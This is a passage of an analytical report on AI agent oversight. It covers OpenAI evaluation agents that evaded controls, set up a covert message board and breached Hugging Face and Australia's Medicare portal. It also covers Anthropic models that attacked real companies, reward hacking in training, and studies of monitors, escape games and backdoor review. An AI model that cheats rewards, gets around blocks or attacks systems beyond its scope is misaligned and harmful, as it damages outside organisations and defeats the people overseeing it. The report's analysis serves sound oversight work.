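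OpenAI also hadn't meant to give its agents impossible tasks. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators estimate 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. Most employees with an impossible assignment would tell a manager or give up. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and the longer the agents worked on a problem, the more likely they were to use the board.

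Earlier training had made this worse. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or tampering with the systems around them, and that both behaviors became more common as training went on. The company could have discovered this sooner, but its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs.

Much of the behaviour was foreseeable by July, because in May agents had already used the server to communicate and reach the internet, and had looked for test material on Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have predicted which new weakness they would find, but it had good reason to expect them to look for one. When it rebuilt the server on 6 July, it closed the routes it knew about, but the agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours later. They also found a new way to leave messages, and OpenAI notes that the model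 responsible had trained while the earlier message board existed.

### The warnings people misread

The agents were not especially stealthy. They scanned the network, crashed a server and left thousands of messages in a shared directory, which a careful human intruder would have avoided. People received the signals but underestimated them.

An internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. Agents are supposed to hack in a hacking test, so staff may have noticed the misconduct but mistaken it for ordinary test activity.

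After the outage, responders recognised an administrator-level compromise. They had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI treated the incident mainly as a flaw in the server. It fixed the flaw, reported it to the developer and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

An employee who secretly created an administrator account would probably have lost all access while the company investigated, but OpenAI did not stop all use of the research model until 25 July. The agents received a more lenient response than a person would have, so the equal-controls position would have supported stricter treatment.

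Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring connected the relevant signals but failed to alert the on-call team, according to Tech Trenches. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each early probe on its own fell below the thresholds for escalation. The intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

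The volume of evidence then made the investigation harder. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events to examine, and SANS says they were full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled malicious software. Hugging Face used AI agents to do in hours work that would usually take days. Commercial models' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers. Capable AI can therefore improve detection and response if defenders have arranged access to it before an attack.

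### Whether the failure was mainly organisational

These missed warnings support a different reading of the case, that OpenAI's decisions mattered more than the agents' capabilities. OpenAI noticed the activity in time to stop it and had the authority to do so. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June and kept such runs suspended until someone understood the message board, the July intrusion would probably not have happened. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

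OpenAI also says its production safeguards would have flagged the conduct. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses for its coding product reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of the original rate. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI says its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

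These results come from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI made the comparisons after it knew what to look for. It had turned off its filter for cyber activity because ExploitGym's exercises involve hacking, so the filter would have flagged the assigned work along with any misconduct. Reducing the agents' tendency to attack is more useful, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven attackers instead of 700, and a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data. An alert also achieves little if staff decide that nothing needs to stop, as they did on 27 June.

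The organisational explanation is convincing for the period before 11 July, but less so for 19 July, when staff reacted within hours and the agents still obtained hundreds of secrets. Even a well-run team would have needed an automatic way to halt the agents, or at least a much faster one than OpenAI had. The company is now working on a system that can end an evaluation when the people it alerts do not respond quickly.

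### How long human intruders go unnoticed

*M-Trends 2025*, a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, found that intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 26 days when an outside organisation other than the attacker notified the victim.

By that standard, OpenAI's agents were not unusually hard to notice. They took over the package server on 26 June, and the compromise was discovered about nine days later, on 5 July, although the first alert came within a day. They regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert of 19 July came 11 and a half days later. Hugging Face did considerably better than Mandiant's median. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, according to a passage from the company's timeline that skybrian reproduced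 in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

The comparison is rough. Mandiant counts only intrusions that someone eventually discovered, and its cases may not be typical because they come from its own investigations. Most also involve outsiders who broke in, whereas OpenAI's agents were already working inside the company's systems with valid credentials. A dishonest employee with the same access might go unnoticed for much longer than 11 days.

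The number of days an intruder goes unnoticed also doesn't show how much it can do each day. The actions that Hugging Face reconstructed averaged about 3,900 a day. At that rate, a group of agents that went unnoticed for Mandiant's median of 11 days would take about 43,000 actions, while one person taking 480 a day would take about 5,300.

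## Whether a more capable agent's errors are harder to foresee and to notice

OpenAI's staff saw the warnings before the July intrusion and misread them, so the case gives little evidence about whether an agent's skill hides its errors. An overseer who knows less than the agent might fail to foresee its errors, or fail to notice them when they happen. One problem can occur without the other. For example, a bank can't foresee which customer will present a forged cheque, but its clerks can often spot the forgery.

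### Predicting a stronger player

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the best-known argument that a more capable agent's actions are harder to predict, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it further. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to predict its every move when they built a program that played better than they did.

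They could still predict the result. As a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win, a combination that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes in detail. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on the second half of this claim:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−gap/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Someone who knows the two ratings and nothing else about chess can expect the stronger player to score about 91 points in 100 games. The expected score is 0.99 with a gap of 800 points. It is 0.5 between equal players, whose games are the hardest to predict.

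Knowing that an agent is skilled is less useful to a security team than it is for predicting a chess game, where everyone knows what the player wants and only the result counts. Suppose a company tells a skilled agent to delete last month's test accounts. The agent's skill is a good reason to expect that the accounts will disappear, but not that the customer orders will survive, unless the agent is also trying to protect them. And if the agent has a goal that nobody knows about, the company can't use the agent's skill to predict the result.

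The argument is also about good moves, but a security team has to foresee bad ones. Copying a stronger player's blunders doesn't make anyone a better player, so the argument doesn't rule out a weaker player predicting them. An accountant who can't program may still learn that an agent regularly confuses two time zones. Whether people can foresee a capable agent's errors depends on how regular those errors are, which researchers can measure.

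A team may not need to predict each action an agent will take. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but knows that the grandmaster won't move a rook diagonally. Preventive limits can similarly assure a company that an agent won't take certain actions, unless the agent gets around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Whether failures follow a pattern

The explainer *What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares a champion with an opponent who chooses at random among reasonable-looking moves. Both players' moves are equally hard to predict, but the champion will almost certainly win, while the result against the random player is uncertain. A failing AI model could resemble the champion by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or the random player by doing something different each time.

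Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats from one attempt to the next, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer. Variance comes from differences between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

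Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025 and far less capable than today's best. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, failures became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder tasks take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also less consistent, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

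Model size had a more mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe this second trend as noisy.

The measure is easier to interpret for a single test that a model either passes or fails. For the programming problems, the researchers used squared differences from a perfect score. If a model fails one such test in a share f of its attempts, its error is f, its bias² is f², and its variance is f × (1 − f). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − f. The same calculation works for two of the UK AI Security Institute's results, if an attack counts as a failure:

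| Failure | Share of attempts (f) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that always occurs | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 starting its attack, in replays | 83% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra completing an attack, in simulation | 29.2% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| A fault in one attempt in 200 | 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

Mythos 5 was quite predictable once it reached that decision. Astra was harder to predict from one run to the next, although each attack it completed was a purposeful series of steps. So a high score on this measure doesn't mean that an individual failure is aimless. For example, a model that deliberately sabotaged one run in 200 would score 0.995.

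This is a reason to be cautious about Hägele and colleagues' broader conclusion that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They also chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the models' training objectives fitted those tasks well. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers train them on a badly chosen objective. OpenAI's agents, which had earned rewards for cheating during training, may be an example.

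Inconsistent failures are harder to find in advance than consistent ones. If a fault occurs every time an agent does a certain task, one test run reveals it. If it occurs in one run in 200, a tester who does 30 runs has only a 14% chance of seeing it, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance. An agent that did the task 20,000 times a year would produce about 100 such faults. The company using it could estimate that total fairly well without being able to predict which runs would go wrong, so it could calculate the expected harm but wouldn't know when to intervene.

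When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that this is impractical for real-world actions, which people usually can't undo between attempts. A company could, however, have an agent plan a risky operation several times and stop if the plans disagree. That would catch some inconsistent errors, but a consistent one would appear in every plan.

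### AI overseers in four games

After an error happens, the overseer has to notice it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how this depends on the capability gap. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The ratings use the Elo scale, as in chess, so when two models are 400 points apart, people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

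Being better at conversation by 400 points doesn't make a model better at lying, or at catching liars, by the same amount. The researchers therefore gave each model separate ratings for its play as Guard and as Houdini in each game, and drew lines showing how those ratings rise with general capability. From these lines they estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above it:

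| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success | What greater capability does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% | Helps both sides, but helps the villagers more |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Helps the judge, but not the debaters |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% | Helps the attacker more than the reviewer |
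| Wargames | A monitor must prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Helps the monitor, but hardly helps the AI |

Debate's higher success rate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The results also depend on which side starts with the advantage. In Wargames, greater capability helps the monitor but not the escaper, yet the monitor still usually loses at this capability gap. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight method should favour the overseer from the start and reward the overseer's intelligence more than the attacker's.

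The percentages are rough. The models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, and the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated beyond any match that was played. In the Backdoor Code games themselves, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half the time against the weakest reviewers. The estimates also assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check in the chain has to succeed, and two checks that each succeed 80% of the time would both succeed only 64% of the time.

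Backdoor Code provides the most direct evidence on whether skill makes misconduct harder to notice, and skill had no such effect there. More capable models won more often because they more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the reviewer. In the expected-harm formula, greater capability produced more incidents but did not lower d, the chance of catching each one. The programs were short and the backdoors were often obvious to humans, so this result may not hold for an attack spread across a large codebase.

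### People as overseers

Later experiments have put people in the overseer's position. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

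More skilled overseers dealt with more of the hidden faults: 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Everyone received code with the same planted faults, so this comes close to varying the capability gap by changing only the overseer's skill. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and other differences between the groups may have contributed. Experience with AI agents, unlike experience with Python, had no detectable effect.

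People also paid more attention just after something had visibly gone wrong. When a task with a hidden fault came directly after one in which the checks had failed, participants caught the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that an agent that usually does good work may be harder to oversee because it gives people few reminders to look closely.

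Dissanayake and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so their results can't show whether a more capable agent's own mistakes would be subtler. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that controlled studies across the field mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI systems in real workplaces is only beginning.

A second AI model can sometimes make up for what a person doesn't know. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to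 57.6%. It started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief.

A single AI adviser that argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others did not improve accuracy. That arrangement is closer to how most companies use agents, since the agent that did the work usually also explains it. Groups of people did better than individuals. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when participants' votes were weighted.

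Even so, individuals who had read the debate still chose the false statement 42% of the time. Replacing people with weaker AI models did not reliably help either. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can also mislead a human judge by the way it frames entirely true evidence.

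### Review at a company that doubled its output

In ordinary work, an overseer may miss errors because there is too much to read, even when each piece is simple. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

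The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth may have had causes other than AI tools, and He et al. use a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times for the tools' effect on an individual developer.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to receive a human approval with no comment.

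Yet the usual signs of quality barely changed. The merge rate, the share of proposed changes that the company accepted, slipped from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly. One explanation is that the AI-written code was sound and the company had been doing more human review than it needed. But engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it, so a flat revert rate could also mean that the code contained more faults and people noticed a smaller share of them. Invented figures show how both could produce the same statistics, assuming that engineers reverse every faulty change they notice:

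| | Before AI | After, if the code is as sound as before | After, if faults are more common and harder to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,090 | 2,090 |
| Share with a fault | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of faults that people notice | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Reversals | 20 (2%) | 42 (2%) | 42 (2%) |
| Faults that nobody notices | 20 | 42 | 125 |

The company's data offer some support for the more reassuring explanation. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The company could learn more by having engineers slowly examine a random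 sample of merged changes, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically eight percentage points lower for those that did. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest.

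Reviewers now also look less closely at code that shows no sign of AI use, so the agents' superior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Volume alone can lower d, as it does for a developer who gets 1,000 approval requests a day.

### Formal proof

Mathematics offers the best evidence that a capability gap need not prevent checking, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Formal proofs make it possible to check whole arguments this way. The author writes each step in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that it follows from earlier steps under fixed rules. The program rejects invalid steps however capable the author is, and it can do so without understanding the proof or being able to find it.

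In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. An internal version of its Astra model had found them. Quartz (2026) reported that the release included a 249-page manuscript and Lean files for all ten, none of which used "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At that price, a model could produce proofs much faster than specialists could read them, though a program could check them as fast as they were produced.

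Ordinary written proofs lack this protection. First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level problems (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. An overseer without that expertise would have had to accept the proofs unchecked or find a specialist.

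Lean doesn't remove the need for human judgement. The program confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't confirm that the statement means what people think it means. If a definition is slightly wrong, a valid proof may establish something trivial. This matters in the August release because, by OpenAI's account, the same model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. The check also doesn't cover the explanations in the manuscript or the model's description of its own thinking. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. Despite these limits, a mathematician can compare ten statements and their definitions with the original problems far faster than they can verify 249 pages of argument.

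People can also do the checking themselves, if someone breaks the work into small enough questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses how a person might test a model's claim through a series of questions. Its guarantees depend on how often a single check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim has at most a 30% chance of surviving one check and at most a 0.24% chance of surviving five in a row. Both rates have to stay within those limits whatever the model has said before, because its answers can steer the person towards questions that fail to expose a false claim. In the experiment on debate, by contrast, people had no sure way of testing what they read.

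### The kinds of work a weaker overseer can check

Few jobs in a company can be checked in full the way a proof can, but many have a part that can. Before an agent's deletion of test accounts takes effect, a short program could compare the database with a copy and reject the change if any other record is missing. That check would have saved the customer orders, and whoever wrote it would not have needed to know why the agent wanted to rebuild a table. The same approach works for accounts that must balance, schedules that must not double-book a room, and transfers that must preserve every record. In each case, someone can say beforehand what makes a result correct, and testing for that takes far less skill than producing the result.

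Software only partly meets these conditions. Automatic tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, most participants missed planted faults that had passed every test. Anyone can notice some faults, such as a website that stops working, but by then the damage may already be done.

A weaker reviewer is at the greatest disadvantage when the fault is something missing or hidden, such as an unguarded entrance in a security design, the one contrary study left out of a research summary, or a backdoor in a large program. The reviewer has to think of the fault before looking for it, and an author who knows more can make mistakes the reviewer has never heard of. A second agent can help by pointing to a particular line or document, so the reviewer only has to judge that. This works best if the reviewer can confirm the point directly. If the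 reviewer can only weigh one confident explanation against another, the debate experiments suggest a modest improvement at best.

A correct result also doesn't show that the agent behaved well while producing it. In the test OpenAI's agents were taking in July, a program could confirm a flag instantly, but a stolen flag was just as valid as an earned one. Similarly, Lean would accept a valid proof even if the agent had broken into another company's server while producing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to assess agents' actions as they happen.

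## Suspending a model and dismissing an employee after misconduct

After discovering misconduct, an organisation has to stop the harm, contain whatever the employee or model has already reached, find the cause, repair the damage and deter a repeat. Employers have familiar ways of doing this with staff, but some of these methods work differently with a model, and deterrence may not work at all.

| Purpose | With an employee | With a model |
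|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Disable one person's accounts | Halt every copy that could do the same thing |
| Contain it | Replace the passwords that person knew | Replace any credential a copy could have read, and look for accounts or notes that copies left behind |
| Find the cause | Interview the person and read the logs | Read transcripts, replay the decision and examine the training |
| Repair the damage | Restore data and tell the people affected | The same, possibly across thousands of runs |
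| Deter a repeat | Threaten dismissal or prosecution | No known equivalent, though the developer can retrain the model |

If one of twenty engineers deletes a table out of spite, the company can dismiss that engineer and keep the other nineteen. Twenty copies of one model share any bad tendency, so ending only the session that deleted the table would leave nineteen copies that could do the same. The company has to suspend every copy that might face a similar situation, or at least take away its deletion rights.

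A single correction can also reach every copy of a model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, apparently to get a higher score. The company discarded three days of training, went back to a version saved before the behavior began, and changed the exercises that had taught it. An employer can't restore an employee to an earlier state in this way. OpenAI did something closer to suspending and reinstating an employee when a model built for very long tasks misbehaved in limited internal use. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the misbehavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

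Suspending every copy also affects people whose copies did not misbehave. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the US administration to lift a ban affecting Anthropic's models, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Many of them had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but a company that relies on one model for its security work would face a real problem if it suddenly lost access.

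### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), it then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

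The agent had found a way to make the server run commands sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or kept access to the server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and had found a way around them. The breach was reckless by the definitions used here, because the agent got around the blocks while still trying to answer the question it had been given.

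After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs and discovered the breach, which it had documented by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email during a routine check the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, and Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time.

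| Period (Australian dates) | Length | What held things up |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record, 19 June–12 August | At most 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had noticed the breach |
| Internal record to email, 12 August–10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI wanted more facts first |
| Email to portal offline, 10–15 September | About 5½ days | The email waited in a public inbox, then staff had to verify the flaw |
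| Portal offline to prime minister's office, 15–19 September | 4 days | Officials had rated the impact as low and briefed their own minister first |

The agent's capability could explain part of the first delay but none of the others, and even the first had little to do with technical sophistication. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

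The number of runs made the search harder. OpenAI said its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. The company could have avoided much of this searching by monitoring all its agents as they worked. Its agents have not become any less capable since then, but according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

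The 29-day delay was a human decision. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical contacts. The agent's run was over by then, so the delay gave it no more time in the portal, but anyone else who found the flaw could still have exploited it. If OpenAI had sent the same email on 12 August and the agency had reacted at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks sooner.

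Kwon apologised at the hearing and promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations even when it had only partial information. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' activity as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It tried to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

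All three incidents took place during hacking exercises run with an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open. The models responded differently when they found evidence that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and each time it continued.
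- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the application was unrelated to the exercise, it stopped by itself.

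It would be unfair to dismiss an employee for following instructions that misdescribed the network, at least for anything the employee did before realising the truth. Anthropic similarly had to deal with both the internet connection and Opus 4.7's willingness to carry on against a target it knew to be real. Suspending Opus 4.7 would have left the connection open, so the next model in the same exercise could have caused the same trouble. Correcting the connection alone would have left Opus 4.7 just as willing to continue against a real target.

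Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour. If that is right, the company could stop the harm by halting one kind of test, without withdrawing the models from customers. A suspension has to cover every copy running under the dangerous conditions, which may be far fewer than the copies in use.

### What the companies paused and restarted

Both companies stopped some work in 2026, though headlines about paused training could make the stoppage sound broader than it was. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Anthropic says the pause applied only to higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

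| Start | Company | What stopped | What restarted, and on what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | Changes resumed after about a month, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations | Running again by 31 August, with stronger isolation and real-time monitoring |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Most restarted with a new monitor, but some were still off on 31 August |
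| July | OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Restarted one by one as OpenAI judged each safe |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run | The training resumed after two weeks, and the largest run on 28 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |

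OpenAI announced the August measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave the restart date for the largest run in a later post, *Path to Astra*. It imposed the September pause after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded in some places by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI repaired before training resumed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

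OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

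OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Shelving a release protects customers, but the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. A company that keeps using an unreleased model still needs to restrict what the model can access. The Astra line continued after the decision, and AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

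### Whether a pause is worth its cost

OpenAI says its new security work has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring and paused most new product features. Companies that slow down also risk losing customers to faster competitors.

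In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The argument against such a promise is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. That is a reasonable objection to a long halt in all development, but it applies less to the pauses of 2026, which lasted weeks and mostly covered particular activities.

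Pausing training without repairing anything only postpones the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that training carries an expected harm of $1 million a day and that each day of a pause costs $5 million. An 11-day pause costs $55 million and avoids $11 million of harm, so it isn't worthwhile by itself. If the company uses the pause to make repairs that halve the daily harm, it avoids another $177 million over the remaining 354 days of the year. The total benefit is then more than three times the cost, unless the company could have made the same repairs without pausing.

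Some of the 2026 pauses led to repairs. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that rewarded cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, rather than ad hoc decisions by each company.

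More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development if necessary. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed their letter, also warned that laboratories may need to slow down as monitoring becomes less reliable. Coordination would weaken the objection about competitors. It would also help because the developer bears the cost of a pause, while much of the harm from misconduct falls on others. In the Medicare case, OpenAI ran the agent, and an Australian agency had to take its portal offline.

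### Finding the cause

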